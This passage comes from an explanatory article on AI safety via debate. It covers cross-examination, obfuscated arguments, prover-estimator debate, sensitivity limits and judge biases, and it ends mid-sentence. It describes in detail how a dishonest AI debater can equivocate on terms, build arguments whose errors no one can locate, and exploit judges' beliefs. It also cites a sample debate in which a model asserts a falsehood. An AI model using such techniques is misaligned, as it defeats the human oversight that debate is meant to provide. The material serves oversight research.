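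The word "between" causes the same trouble in the prime-counting debate described earlier. If the range between 5 and 10 includes 5, the subclaim that it contains 2 primes is true, but the total counts 5 twice. If the range starts after 5, the subclaim is false. A defender who can wait to define the range until the challenger objects will include 5 if the challenger disputes the count and exclude it if the challenger disputes the sum.

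### Questioning a copy saved earlier

Barnes first thought of making the debaters write down in advance every claim they would use. But nobody could list everything they might need to say to an opponent looking for gaps. As Barnes recalled to Filan, Christiano mentioned the problem to Chelsea Voss, who had worked on a similar mechanism in complexity theory. Voss suggested putting the question to a version of the debater that doesn't know what happened later.

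The resulting procedure is called *cross-examination*, and it works as follows:

1. Whenever a debater makes a statement, the program that runs the debate saves a copy of that debater.
2. The debate continues, and the players choose a branch. The copy doesn't know which one.
3. The opponent picks an earlier statement and asks the copy about it in at most 200 characters.
4. The copy answers, also in at most 200 characters.
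5. The opponent can repeat the question about ten times, and can show the judge one of the answers in place of an argument.

Language models are easy to cross-examine. In their paper on doubly-efficient debate, Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest running several copies of the model, or removing messages from its context before asking it the question. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) presents cross-examination as a remedy for *path-dependent lying*, in which a debater calls a proposition true on one path through the argument and false on another. The opponent makes the debater commit to an answer before the debater knows the path, and the debater is penalized for contradicting that answer.

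In the iceberg debate, the challenger asks whether "the iceberg's displacement" refers to the ice and air below the waterline or only to the ice. The copy can't tell which answer will be convenient, because it doesn't know whether the players are debating the premise or the inference. But the question must be neutral, or the copy could guess which answer that is.

If the copy answers "only the ice", the challenger makes an inference objection, because more ice under water doesn't mean the total displacement has increased. If the copy answers "the ice and the air", the challenger makes a premise objection, because the air escapes rather than sinking lower. In both cases, the challenger can quote the answer if the defender tries to change the meaning.

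In the prime-counting debate that Barnes and colleagues describe, the honest player asks the dishonest player to define "between" in mathematical symbols before either player objects. The dishonest player answers that the range includes numbers greater than 5, up to and including 10. The honest player therefore disputes the count, and the last round is about whether this range contains one prime or two.

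### Consistent answers, contradictions and refusals

If a defender's copies always give the same answer, the defender has in effect chosen one reading of the ambiguous term at the start. One of the statements must be false on that reading, and the challenger knows which one, so the proof applies again.

A defender could instead answer at random. If the copies are equally likely to give either answer, the chance that ten of them agree is 1 in 512. If they answer "only the ice" 90% of the time, ten copies will agree in about 35% of cases, but this hardly helps the defender. The challenger can act on the more common answer, and if the defender later claims to have meant the ice and the air, nearly every copy will contradict this.

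An honest debater has less to fear than a dishonest one from questions put to its copies. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) argued that debaters' claims create commitments, and that consistency should usually favour the debater who describes the world accurately. But a dishonest challenger can choose which answer to quote. If each answer from an honest debater's copies has a 5% chance of being careless, ten questions will produce at least one careless answer about 40% of the time. A reader of the report by Barnes and colleagues worried about a related trick, in which a debater asks something so obscure and irrelevant that even honest copies disagree.

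The judge must then decide whether two answers really conflict. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), a study of free-text debates, notes that judges can't always tell whether a debater has lied.

The copy may also refuse to choose, or say that neither option is right. Barnes and colleagues hope the challenger can rephrase the question to meet any genuine concern, then quote the replies to show that the defender is being evasive. They also argue that a defender who won't say whether a statement is true shouldn't be able to rely on it later, because the challenger can show the judge the refusal. They still think some mixture of evasion and inconsistency might defeat cross-examination. Refusing can also be honest. A debater who meant the effect of the iceberg's weight would be right to say that neither volume was intended, but a judge who knows little physics might mistake this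 for evasion.

### Clarification during the main debate

If a term has only two meanings, the challenger can ask which one the defender intends before objecting. Barnes and colleagues accept that this would handle the simplest cases. However, every question and answer in the main debate uses some of the judge's limited attention. A yes-or-no question can at best halve the number of readings, so identifying one of the 18 readings of the iceberg phrase could take five questions. At 200 characters for each question and each answer, that is up to 2,000 characters, eight times the length of a player's whole argument in a round. Cross-examination takes place outside the main debate, and the judge sees only the exchange a player chooses to quote.

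Once the players have chosen a branch, asking the defender which reading they meant is of little use, because by then the defender knows which one is convenient. The challenger can still explain that the defender used the phrase differently in an earlier round. Barnes and colleagues' sample explanation for the iceberg debate uses about 220 of the 250 available characters and requires the judge to keep both rounds in mind. They found that this approach didn't work reliably, and expected it to do worse with less familiar concepts.

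Some concepts are too long to settle with any practical number of questions. Barnes and colleagues illustrate this with a computation whose memory is too large for the judge to read. The defender claims a false final result and gives a short, vague description of the memory at the halfway point. The honest challenger knows the true halfway state and the state that would lead to the false result. The two states differ in at least one *bit*, a 0 or 1 in the memory, so the challenger asks for that bit. The error is in the second half if the defender's answer matches the true state, and in the first half otherwise.

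After another round or two, the players are debating a stretch in the middle of the computation, and the defender has described its beginning, midpoint and end only vaguely. Suppose the memory holds 1,000 bits and the description of the midpoint rules out nothing. The midpoint then has 2^1000 possible states, and a hundred answers about single bits still leave 2^900. Many of these may fit some reading of the beginning, and many others may fit some reading of the end, even if none fits both. The defender can therefore defend whichever half the challenger disputes.

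Cross-examination helps if, for every bit, the copies saved at the start give one answer more than half the time. The challenger then acts as if the defender had written all these answers down, and follows the error to a single step that involves few enough bits for the judge to check. If the defender changes one of those bits to make the step look correct, the challenger asks the saved copies about it. The chance that at least one of ten copies contradicts the defender is over 99.9%.

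In theory, when debaters have unlimited computing power, cross-examination extends debate from PSPACE to NEXP, the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check in exponential time. Barnes and colleagues also report that it seemed to help in several practical examples, but they did not measure how much.

### Predicting the opponent

The challenger in the long computation acts on far more answers than anyone could ask for, so it has to predict them. Barnes and colleagues assume that the debaters can do this because they are copies of the same model and each knows everything the other knows. Barnes told Filan that they would also share *activations*, the numbers a neural network computes internally as it processes text. Without this sharing, two copies could think about different things, and each might work out only its own side of the argument. The challenger in the prime-counting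 debate can ask what "between" means before choosing, so it doesn't need to predict the answer.

*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) describes a version of debate in which debaters can use transparency tools to inspect the internals of their opponent's earlier copies. Good enough tools might reveal what a debater meant even when its answers are evasive.

People can't save copies of themselves, so the OpenAI team needed other methods for its human debaters. In one method, a player who gets an unexpected answer can return to the round where the ambiguous term first appeared and play on from there with its meaning settled. This requires good faith, since a losing player could keep going back.

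Another approach gives each debater a teammate who sees the debate only up to the disputed statement. In the 2020 proposal, the teammate and the debater both answer the question, and the challenger's own teammate guesses who gave which answer. A correct guess wins the debate. Another reader pointed out that a blind guess is right half the time, so a dishonest team with less than a 50% chance of winning has a reason to demand this test. In a later version described by Barnes and Christiano, the teammate simply answers the questions, which gives debaters a reason to leave clear notes about what they mean.

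None of this resolves an ambiguity in the original question, which neither debater wrote. Barnes and Christiano appointed a "question-definer" to do that. This person knew about as much physics as the judge and explained what the question meant without seeing the debate or the answer.

Cross-examination might also make training unstable. A dishonest debater does best when its answers match those of its saved copies but its opponent, another copy of the same model, can't predict them. Barnes and colleagues compare this to a game of rock-paper-scissors between two teams of two, in which all four players are copies of each other. Teammates lose if they make different moves, and they can't agree on a move in secret. If their move is predictable, their opponents can anticipate and beat it. If each picks at random, they make different moves two-thirds of the time. Barnes and colleagues think that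 debate with cross-examination has no equilibrium, meaning no pair of strategies from which neither side would gain by switching, so training might never settle on honest answers.

Li and colleagues avoid this difficulty in their protocol, where honest play is the best strategy for each debater whatever the other does. They expect training to be more stable in games with this property. But their proof needs every subclaim to have a fixed answer, and a defender who shifts between readings avoids giving one.

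## Errors that neither debater can locate

A challenger can know that an argument is wrong without knowing where. If the claim is false, one of the subclaims or *E* must be false too, so a correct objection exists, but the challenger may have to guess which it is. Barnes and Christiano call an argument *obfuscated* when both debaters know that its conclusion is false and that a few of its steps are faulty, but neither can find those steps. The team changed the rules to deal with invalid decompositions and ambiguous terms, but the problem remained and they had no remedy for it. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, lists a solution to obfuscated arguments among the things debate still needs before it can reward the right behaviour.

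### A factor that nobody can find

Barnes and Christiano use RSA-2048, the contest number mentioned earlier, to illustrate the problem. It is the product of two large primes. A computer can quickly show that it isn't prime, but nobody has published its factors.

Suppose a defender claims that it is prime. If it isn't, it must have a factor between 2 and its square root, so the defender picks a number X in that range and offers two subclaims:

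- No number from 2 to X divides RSA-2048.
- No number between X and the square root divides RSA-2048.

Together these subclaims establish the claim, so an objection to the inference would fail. Exactly one of them is false, and the defender chooses X so that each seems equally likely to be the false one. A challenger who could always tell which one was false would halve the range in every round and find the factor after about a thousand rounds. No challenger can do that, so the challenger has to guess, and after one wrong guess every remaining subclaim on that path is true.

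A dishonest challenger can make the same complaint about a good argument. Suppose an honest defender proves that the test for primes is reliable. The challenger replies that some step in the proof must be wrong, though it is hard to say which. When the judge checks steps, she finds every one correct in the honest argument and almost every one correct in the dishonest argument. Barnes and Christiano conclude that the judge can tell the two apart only by checking many steps, and a judge who can do that might as well check both arguments from beginning to end.

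They don't expect this example to cause trouble. The honest defender could explain that a mistake in a short proof is much easier to find than a factor of RSA-2048, so if the critic can't point to a mistake, the proof probably has none. The honest player had no similar argument in their physics debates. As far as they could tell, a dishonest player could construct an obfuscated argument for every physics question they had studied. The player picks a relevant subclaim that is probably true if the answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if the answer is wrong, then repeats this for the subclaim and for the inference. Eventually the player is either defending something true or has collected so many false assumptions that a false claim is easy to support.

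A single error could also overturn the long honest arguments. In the two partly drawn trees mentioned earlier, the largest disagreement at any leaf was between about 100% and 96%. To favour the honest player, the judge often had to be at least 99% confident, which the researchers thought was probably too much to expect.

Barnes has since become less sure that the recipe works for every claim. In a comment on *Prover-Estimator Debate*, a post by Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025), she wrote that the recipe might fail under fairly weak assumptions about how the debaters' knowledge is organised. Irving replied that later experiments had been too small to detect the problem, so there is little evidence about how often it would arise.

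An AI system could easily end up in the challenger's position. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) considers a system that solves a problem in a few steps using shortcuts it learned in training, while an argument that people can check needs many more steps. The system may be highly confident in the answer but unable to judge most of the smaller steps. If a defender gets exactly one of those steps wrong, the challenger has to check them all.

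### Four leaves and one error

The earlier example from formal logic produces an obfuscated argument for any false claim F. The defender starts with "A" and "A implies F", where A is equally likely to be true or false as far as either debater can tell. For example, F could be "9 is prime", and A could be "this digit of pi is even", for a digit far beyond any that computers have computed. As before, "A implies F" is false only if A is true.

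The defender then supports "A" with the help of another such statement, B:

- **1.1** B implies A.
- **1.2** If B implies A, then A.

And it supports "A implies F" with the help of a third, C:

- **2.1** C implies that A implies F.
- **2.2** If C implies that A implies F, then A implies F.

Every inference step here is valid. For instance, anyone who accepts 1.1 and 1.2 has to accept A. The error must therefore be in one of the four leaves, and the table shows which one in each case.

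| A | B | C | 1.1 | 1.2 | 2.1 | 2.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| false | true | either | **false** | true | true | true |
| false | false | either | true | **false** | true | true |
| true | either | true | true | true | **false** | true |
| true | either | false | true | true | true | **false** |

In the first row, B is true and A is false, so 1.1 is false. That makes the condition of 1.2 false, so 1.2 is true. Because A is false, "A implies F" is true, and both 2.1 and 2.2 end in that statement.

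Each row has exactly one false leaf. It is under the premise A in the top two rows and under the inference from A to F in the bottom two. If A, B and C are independent, the four rows are equally likely. A challenger who must choose between disputing the premise and the inference is therefore right half the time. After a second choice, the challenger has a 25% chance of having reached the false leaf.

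The defender can keep splitting statements in this way. A true statement splits into two true ones, and a false statement splits into one true and one false, so the number of leaves doubles at each level but only one leaf is false. With ten levels, there are 1,024 leaves, and a challenger who guesses reaches the false one in one of every 1,024 debates on average. It would take about 3,070 debates to have a 95% chance of exposing the false claim even once, and training would reward the defender for the claim nearly every time. Each debate follows a single path, so the defender needs only ten statements like A for any one debate.

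### Assuming the earlier subclaims

The four leaves show why Barnes and Christiano have debaters assume that earlier answers in the same argument are right, a rule they call *conditioning*. The challenger knows that exactly one leaf is false but not which one.

| Leaf | Probability by itself | Probability if the earlier leaves are true |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 75% | 75% |
| 1.2 | 75% | 67% |
| 2.1 | 75% | 50% |
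| 2.2 | 75% | 0% |
| All four | 32% if multiplied | 0% |

A judge who multiplied the probabilities in the middle column would give the argument a 32% chance of being right, although the challenger is certain that it is wrong. With 1,024 leaves, each leaf by itself would be 99.9% likely to be true, and the product would be about 37%. The right-hand column avoids this mistake, because the fourth leaf must be false if the first three are true.

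The rule also lets the challenger deny the last leaf with complete confidence, assuming the others are true. But this doesn't help locate the error, because if 1.1, 1.2 and 2.1 are true, then 2.2 is true only if F is. A judge who has to rule on 2.2 under those assumptions still has to decide the original question, whether F is true.

The same thing happens with RSA-2048. The challenger can always dispute the upper part of the range, on the assumption that the lower part contains no factor. In the last round, the players debate whether one number just below the square root divides RSA-2048, given that no smaller number does. The judge does the division and almost certainly finds that it doesn't. The challenger reasoned correctly from the assumptions, but one of them was false, and the players are no longer debating it.

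### Giving probabilities instead of choosing a subclaim

In *prover-estimator debate*, Brown-Cohen and colleagues no longer require the challenger to choose. The defender, called the prover, still offers the subclaims, but the challenger, called the estimator, only says how likely each one is to be true. The defender must then show where those probabilities are wrong.

A round works as follows:

1. The challenger has already given a probability for the current claim. The defender says whether it is too high, too low or about right, and offers subclaims.
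2. The challenger gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how they depend on each other.
3. A program draws answers to the subclaims at random according to these probabilities, then uses the agreed aggregator to compute an answer to the claim.
4. The defender gains points if this answer differs from the challenger's probability in the direction the defender predicted, and loses points if it differs in the other direction. The challenger's score is the reverse.
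5. The defender picks the subclaim for the next round. In the last round, the judge's verdict takes the place of the computed answer.

Suppose a dishonest defender supports a false claim with 100 subclaims, one of which is false, and neither debater knows which. The challenger says that the claim has no chance of being true, that exactly one subclaim is false, and that each is therefore 99% likely to be true. These probabilities are consistent, so the defender gains nothing by comparing them. If the defender sends a subclaim to the judge, saying that 99% is too low, they gain 0.01 points in 99 cases out of 100 and lose 0.99 points in the other, for an average gain of zero. To do better, the defender would have to know where the error is.

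An honest defender can still win if the challenger lies. Take a version of Li and colleagues' example in which the defender says, truthfully, that 400 of the 600 papers on a modelling assumption are correct and support it, so the assumption is justified. The challenger gives this claim a probability of only 60%, which is 40 points too low. To be consistent, the challenger must also give a 40% chance that the papers supporting the assumption are not a majority. That would require at least 100 of the 400 papers to be wrong, so the challenger must expect at least 40 of them to be wrong on average. Spread evenly, this lowers each paper's probability by 10 points. The defender can then dispute the probability of any one of them. The stakes are four times as large in the next round, so the challenger can't gain by spreading out the lie.

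If all 600 papers had to be right, the challenger could divide the same lie into much smaller errors. It would need to lower the probability that each paper is right by less than 0.07 percentage points, which a judge who checked one paper would hardly notice.

*Stability* describes this difference. In the paper's corrected version of July 2026, an argument is ρ-stable if errors of at most ε in each subclaim's probability change the claim's probability by at most ρε. The argument from 400 of 600 papers has ρ = 4, and the argument that needs all 600 has ρ = 600. The 2025 version measured errors in conditional probabilities instead. The stakes grow by a factor of ρ in each round, and the number of debates needed for a useful training signal grows roughly as ρ to the power of the number of rounds.

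The proof that the challenger can defend itself shows only that suitable probabilities exist and that a circuit not too much larger than the defender's could compute them. The procedure that constructs this circuit requires the correct answers, so nobody can run it. The bound on the circuit's size contains a factor of 2 to the power 3*q*, where *q* is the number of subclaims. With ten subclaims that factor is about a billion, so the proof gives no practical assurance for an argument with 600. The guarantee also holds on average over many questions, not for each one.

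The debaters also need similar knowledge. A reader of Brown-Cohen and Irving's post asked what happens if only the defender knows where the flaw is, and Irving answered that the protocol is for two copies of the same model, or similar models. A much stronger defender could make arguments the challenger can't handle.

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) tried training models with the protocol. Llama models with 1 to 8 billion parameters debated multiple-choice questions about long passages, and larger models judged. The smallest challenger's accuracy stayed at around 60%, and its defender hardly changed during training. In a sample debate from the 3-billion-parameter model, the first subclaim did not represent the original claim, and the next had no direct connection to the first. The debate therefore went wrong at the inference, before anyone could test the probabilities.

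Guan and Hou attribute the failure to a mismatch between the protocol's incentives and the way such models learn, rather than to model size. But their experiments can't separate these explanations, since all the models were small and the debates were short. Guan and Hou also trained the challenger directly on the judge's answers instead of using the protocol's rewards, and did not measure obfuscation.

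### Objecting that a claim is too sensitive

Li and colleagues again let the challenger choose the subclaim, but at random, so the challenger doesn't need to know which one is false. This works only if it would take errors in many subclaims to make the defender's answer wrong. The challenger may therefore object that the claim's *sensitivity* is too high, meaning that errors in a few subclaims could overturn it.

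In the papers example, the defender counts two-thirds of the papers as in favour. If the defender is lying about the majority, at least a sixth of all the papers must have been wrongly counted in favour. One-sixth is a quarter of two-thirds, so a challenger who picks at random from the papers counted in favour has at least a 25% chance of catching a lie, which makes the sensitivity 4.

If the defender says that 50 out of 99 papers are in favour, an error about any one of those 50 would reverse the majority, so the sensitivity is 50. Checking one of the 50 at random might catch a single lie only 2% of the time.

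To calculate a decomposition's sensitivity, the challenger considers every set of answers that would change the aggregator's output if reversed together. The challenger then weights the subclaims so that every such set has a total weight of at least 1 and the total weight of all subclaims is as small as possible. That smallest total is the sensitivity, which mathematicians call *fractional block sensitivity*. For the 600 papers, each of the 400 supporting papers gets a weight of 1/100, so the sensitivity is 4.

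| Decomposition | Errors that would overturn it | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote, 400 of 600 in favour | any 100 of the 400 | 4 |
| Majority vote, 50 of 99 in favour | any one of the 50 | 50 |
| AND of *n* subclaims, all answered "true" | any one | *n* |
| AND of *n* subclaims, some answered "false" | all those answered "false" | 1 |
| The list of papers is complete AND 400 of 600 are in favour | the completeness claim, or any 100 of the 400 | 5 |

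The last row is the remedy described earlier for incomplete lists. The challenger should dispute the completeness of the list one time in five, and otherwise dispute a supporting paper picked at random. In the row above it, the defender argues that the claim is false. If the claim is true, every subclaim the defender called false is also true, so the challenger can dispute any of them.

The challenger also uses the weights, picking each subclaim with probability proportional to its weight. If the defender's answer to the claim is wrong, correcting all the wrong answers to the subclaims would change the output, so these wrong answers have a total weight of at least 1. If the sensitivity is at most ρ, the challenger picks one of them with probability at least 1/ρ. Over *d* rounds, the chance of ending at a false leaf is at least ρ^(−*d*).

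With a sensitivity of 4 and three rounds, one debate has a 1 in 64 chance of catching the lie, even though a tree with 600 subclaims at every step has 216 million leaves. About 190 debates would give a 95% chance of catching it at least once.

The developers set a maximum sensitivity before the debate. If a decomposition exceeds it, the defender loses at once. Checking this is also a calculation, so the judge doesn't have to decide whether the argument is too fragile.

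Limiting the sensitivity of each round doesn't stop a defender from building a fragile argument over many rounds. Each split in the ten-level logic argument is an AND of two subclaims, with a sensitivity of 2, so it would pass a limit of 4. But the challenger's chance of finding the error over ten rounds is still 1 in 1,024. The developers have to limit the number of rounds as well, or run thousands of debates.

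The sensitivity objection and the inference objection both concern the argument's structure, and neither requires the challenger to name a false subclaim. A challenger who makes an inference objection argues that the claim could be false even if all the subclaims are true. A challenger who makes a sensitivity objection accepts that the step is valid but argues that a small error would be enough to remove the claim's support. If the defender has counted only 60 of the 99 papers, an inference objection is correct. If the defender has counted all 99 and found 50 in favour, the majority vote is valid and only the sensitivity objection can succeed.

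A successful inference objection shows that the defender's argument is bad, but a successful sensitivity objection can defeat an argument even when all its subclaims are true and all its steps are valid.

### Sound arguments that lose

If exactly 50 of the 99 papers are in favour, an honest defender still loses under a limit of 4. So does a defender who offers a correct proof that depends on all 100 of its lemmas. Splitting the argument into smaller steps doesn't help much, because an AND of 1,024 subclaims has a sensitivity of 1,024 in one round, and the sensitivities of ten rounds with two subclaims each multiply to the same number.

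The stability condition in prover-estimator debate is the same as a limit on sensitivity. A defender can't gain on average by using an unstable argument for a false claim, but the protocol may be unable to judge some questions even when both debaters know the answer. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this limitation. They suggest that debaters could prove mathematical subclaims in Lean and use prover-estimator debate for claims that rest on noisy evidence.

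Barnes considers this drawback central. In 2025 she commented that the protocol doesn't solve the examples she and Christiano had used to introduce the problem. Anyone can avoid being fooled by rejecting every argument that might be obfuscated, but accepting the honest arguments that look the same is still difficult. She also pointed out that the definition of stability used at the time excluded any argument in which errors accumulate. The 2026 definition allows errors to grow from one level to the next, but the number of debates grows with them.

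Some of the lost arguments may have more stable versions. Brown-Cohen and Irving show that a defender can make an argument stable by taking a majority vote over enough independent pieces of evidence for each claim people can judge. Barnes thinks the honest players in her physics experiments might have done better with more independent lines of evidence. The majority vote depends on the evidence being independent, which the protocol doesn't check. If 400 papers analyse the same faulty survey, they provide little more support than one.

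For other arguments, Li and colleagues prove that no protocol of this kind can do much better. They imagine a single checker that combines the judge with an honest challenger, sees the whole tree, and can ask for a human judgement about any leaf. If every decomposition in the tree has a sensitivity of at least ρ when all the answers are correct, a checker that gives the right verdict with probability 1 − ε, whatever the truth is, needs at least (1 − 2ε) × ρ^*d* judgements, where *d* is the number of rounds. With a sensitivity of 4, five rounds and 90% accuracy, it needs at least about 820 judgements.

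If the checker asks about 100 of the 1,024 leaves in the ten-level argument, there must be some leaf that it looks at less than 10% of the time. If that leaf is the false one, the checker will usually see exactly what it would see if the whole argument were correct.

This lower bound assumes that every leaf contains a different question, since otherwise one answer could settle many leaves. It also treats human judgement as a black box, so the checker can learn how a person would answer only by asking one. Chen and colleagues cite a related result by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan for proofs with a single untrusted system, which shows that if the outcome depends on every answer being right, the checker has to check them all.

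Real debaters often know more than this. In the debate about 9 primes up to 20, a challenger who chose between the two subclaims at random in each of the four rounds would reach the false leaf once in 16 debates, while one who knows that 9 isn't prime would reach it every time. A limit on sensitivity doesn't account for this difference, so it can reject an argument whose errors the challenger would easily have found. Barnes hopes for a protocol that can detect when the debaters would know which branch contains an error, if there were one.

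*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* proposes that the challenger test the defender on similar questions whose answers the challenger already knows. For RSA-2048, the challenger could multiply two large primes and ask the defender whether the smaller one is below a certain number. A defender who can't factor the product has to guess, and would get twenty of these questions right only about once in a million attempts. If the defender got some wrong, the judge would have good reason to doubt that it knows which ranges contain no factor of RSA-2048. But the challenger has to be able to produce similar questions with known answers, and the post reports that the approach works for some problems and fails for others.

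## How well judges detect faulty inferences

A judge who rules on a disputed inference must assume the subclaims are true and decide only whether the claim follows from them. The judge's own opinion of the claim should make no difference. Psychologists have studied this task for decades, and people do it badly when they already have an opinion about the conclusion.

### Believable conclusions

Evans, Barston and Pollard (1983), in *On the conflict between logic and belief in syllogistic reasoning*, gave people short arguments with two premises and a conclusion. They asked them to assume that the premises were true and say whether the conclusion had to follow. One argument went like this:

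- No addictive things are inexpensive.
- Some cigarettes are inexpensive.
- Therefore, some addictive things are not cigarettes.

The conclusion is true, since alcohol is addictive, but it doesn't follow from the premises. A shop could sell only cigarettes, some cheap and not addictive, the others expensive and addictive. Both premises would be true in that shop, but the conclusion would be false because every addictive thing there would be a cigarette.

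In the first experiment, 92% of the 24 people accepted invalid arguments with believable conclusions, and 92% accepted valid ones, so they could not tell good inferences from bad ones when the conclusion was believable. The acceptance rates averaged over all three experiments were as follows:

| Conclusion | Valid arguments accepted | Invalid arguments accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Believable | 89% | 71% |
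| Unbelievable | 56% | 10% |

A debate judge who behaved in the same way would uphold a correct inference objection only 29% of the time if the false claim sounded true, and 90% of the time if it sounded false. The judge would also reject 44% of valid arguments for surprising conclusions, so a dishonest challenger's frivolous objection to such an argument would have a good chance of succeeding. The earlier calculation of what deters frivolous objections assumed that they succeed 5% of the time.

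The people in these experiments worked alone, though, and nobody pointed out the gap to them. How much a challenger could help depends on why the bias occurs. Evans and colleagues suggested that people examine the logic mainly when they dislike the conclusion. If so, an objection might be enough to make the judge examine the logic. Dube, Rotello and Heit (2010), in *Assessing the belief bias effect with ROCs*, collected confidence ratings as well as yes-or-no answers. They found instead that a believable conclusion makes people readier to say "valid" but no worse at telling valid from invalid arguments. If so, the judge may already partly see the gap, and the challenger has to make it clear enough to overcome a stronger inclination to accept the argument.

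A later reanalysis, *Characterizing belief bias in syllogistic reasoning* (Trippas, Kellen and colleagues, 2018), mostly supports the second account. It combined 22 studies with 993 participants and found that believability did not generally change how well people distinguished valid arguments from invalid ones, although it did for some kinds of people. If the problem is mainly a shifted threshold, a debater can reduce it by restating the argument about something the judge has no opinion on, as Shah did when he compared energy with money. The example of the shop that sells only cigarettes works similarly, because it gives the judge a case where the premises are true and the conclusion is plainly false.

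Language models show the same bias. *Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks* (Lampinen, Dasgupta et al., 2024) tested several models on syllogisms and other logic problems and found that they did better when the logical answer was also believable. *Mitigating Content Effects on Reasoning in Language Models through Fine-Grained Activation Steering* (Valentino, Kim et al., 2025) tried to remove the bias by adjusting models' internal activations while they judged syllogisms. The best method raised accuracy by up to 15 percentage points, but a simpler one did not work on every model. Both studies used older models, and current ones may do much better on three-line syllogisms. However, a debate judge faces longer arguments and a defender looking for steps the judge will wrongly accept.

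### What the judge believed beforehand

Carro and colleagues analysed the answers of 507 people in five experiments. Unlike syllogism experiments, these had debaters but didn't isolate the inference. Each person first said what they believed about a general topic, such as whether supersonic passenger aircraft have ever existed. The person then chose between two more specific statements about the topic, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again.

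The rise in accuracy reported earlier came from one of these experiments, which had 92 participants. The table groups them by what they believed about the general topic. It also gives results for language models that Carro and colleagues instructed to hold a true or false general belief.

| Judge | General belief | Correct before the debate | Correct afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 47 people | true | 61.7% | 70.2% |
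| 45 people | false | 20.0% | 44.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | true | 91.4% | 93.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | false | 13.1% | 8.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | false | 3.5% | 20.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | false | 16.7% | 5.6% |

People who started with a false belief improved most, but they were still wrong more often than right. The groups were small, and only the gain for all 92 people together was statistically significant. Among the models with a false belief, the debate helped Gemini 2.5 Pro and moved the other two further from the truth. Carro and colleagues warn that the models may have been following conflicting instructions, since the prompt told them to keep to an assigned outlook but also to revise it for strong enough reasons.

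A single persuasive adviser raised people's average confidence from 57 to 73 on a 100-point scale, while their accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%. With a debate, 21% of the judges moved from the wrong answer to the right one and 4% moved the other way. An opponent therefore seems to give people some protection against a bad case, whatever kind of objection the opponent raises.

These figures don't measure whether the judges noticed bad inferences, because a judge who picks the right statement for a bad reason counts as correct. In one published debate, the debater defending the true statement said that Concorde began commercial service in 1976 and that the United States banned supersonic flights over its territory in 1973, and concluded that the ban "directly constrained a functioning market". Both dates are right, but a service that began in 1976 doesn't show that there was a market three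 years earlier. The opponent could have made an inference objection, but instead it falsely denied that anyone had built a reliable supersonic airliner. A judge who rejected that denial would have chosen the right statement without noticing the faulty inference.

Prior beliefs matter more in recursive debate than these averages suggest. Debaters in the experiments had to defend statements the researchers assigned, but a dishonest defender in a recursive debate writes its own subclaims, so it can steer towards an inference that people with the judge's beliefs tend to accept. Carro and colleagues cite *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* (2026), in which Voudouris, Witte and Akata show that systematic errors by judges could let dishonest debaters win and suggest juries as a possible remedy.

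Juries helped, except when most members shared a false belief. Carro and colleagues formed 72 groups of three from people who had read the same debate and took each group's majority vote. Accuracy rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it. In the 36 groups where most members held the false general belief, the vote after the debate was right only 41.7% of the time. Giving more confident members more weight raised this to 44.4%. If a false claim sounds plausible to nearly everyone, adding jurors will do little to expose a bad inference that supports it.

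### Finding the first bad step

A judge checking a chain of reasoning has to distinguish a faulty step from a valid step that starts from a wrong result. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) built *ProcessBench* to test whether language models can find the first error in a mathematical solution. It contains 3,400 solutions, many to competition problems, and human experts marked the earliest error in each or confirmed that there was none. The score combines accuracy on faulty and on correct solutions, so a model can't do well by always reporting an error. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 61.9 out of 100, while o1-mini, a smaller model trained to reason at length before answering, scored 87.9. Newer models have since overtaken both, but the gap between them suggests that the time a judge spends working through the steps can matter more than its size.

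When a test requires finding only the earliest error, no one has to decide how to classify the later steps. In the doubling example, one step gave twice 32 as 62, and the next correctly doubled 62 to get 124. Someone who knows that the right value is 128 might call that second step wrong too. In a debate, a challenger who made this mistake and attacked the doubling of 62 as a bad inference would lose.

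In *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math Reasoning with LLMs*, Mukherjee, Chinta and colleagues (2025) distinguish two kinds of error. A *native error* is a fault in the step itself. An *accumulation error* is a step that would be correct if the earlier results it uses were correct. In recursive debate, a challenger should answer a native error with an inference objection and trace an accumulation error back to a false premise.

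In one experiment, researchers had a model identify which earlier steps each new step relied on, then check the new step against only those instead of the whole solution. Error identification improved by 6 to 16 percentage points. A recursive debate helps its judge in much the same way, since the defender lists the subclaims and the judge considers only those. The result supports asking separately whether the premises entail the conclusion, at least for mathematics. However, nobody in this experiment was trying to hide an error, and it is usually clearer what a mathematical step depends on than what a step in an ordinary argument does.

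A debate can also alert a judge to a bad step they would have missed. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen et al., 2026) includes a debate about a puzzle in which the player must make 24 from 3, 3, 7 and 7, using each number exactly once. The question asks which intermediate result is correct. The right answer is 3/7, because (3 + 3/7) × 7 = 24. GPT-4o defends the answer 6, arguing that 3 × 7 = 21 and that adding the other 3 makes 24.

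That arithmetic is true, so a premise objection to it would fail. Claude Sonnet 4 objects that the calculation leaves one 7 unused and therefore doesn't solve the puzzle. In the last round GPT-4o fills this gap with a false statement, claiming that its calculation uses all the numbers. The judge, GPT-4o-mini, chose 6 when it answered alone, but after the debate it chose 3/7 and gave the unused number as a reason. This is only one example, and an easy one because anyone can count the numbers, but it shows a weak judge upholding an inference objection that it had not produced on its own.

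### Settling the dispute without the judge

Jiang and colleagues think weak judges should have to settle as few disputes as possible. In their alternative to debate, two models that disagree look for the *crux*, a "disputed premise, inference step, or subquestion". The models take up to five turns before the judge sees the result. In each turn, both models list their conflicts, say which model has the stronger argument on each, and either keep their own answer or adopt the other's.

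The researchers collected 620 difficult multiple-choice questions on which one model was right and the other wrong. They used two pairs of models, GPT-4o with Claude Sonnet 4 and GLM-4.6 with Kimi K2 Thinking, and two weaker models as judges. Averaged over all the conditions, the results were:

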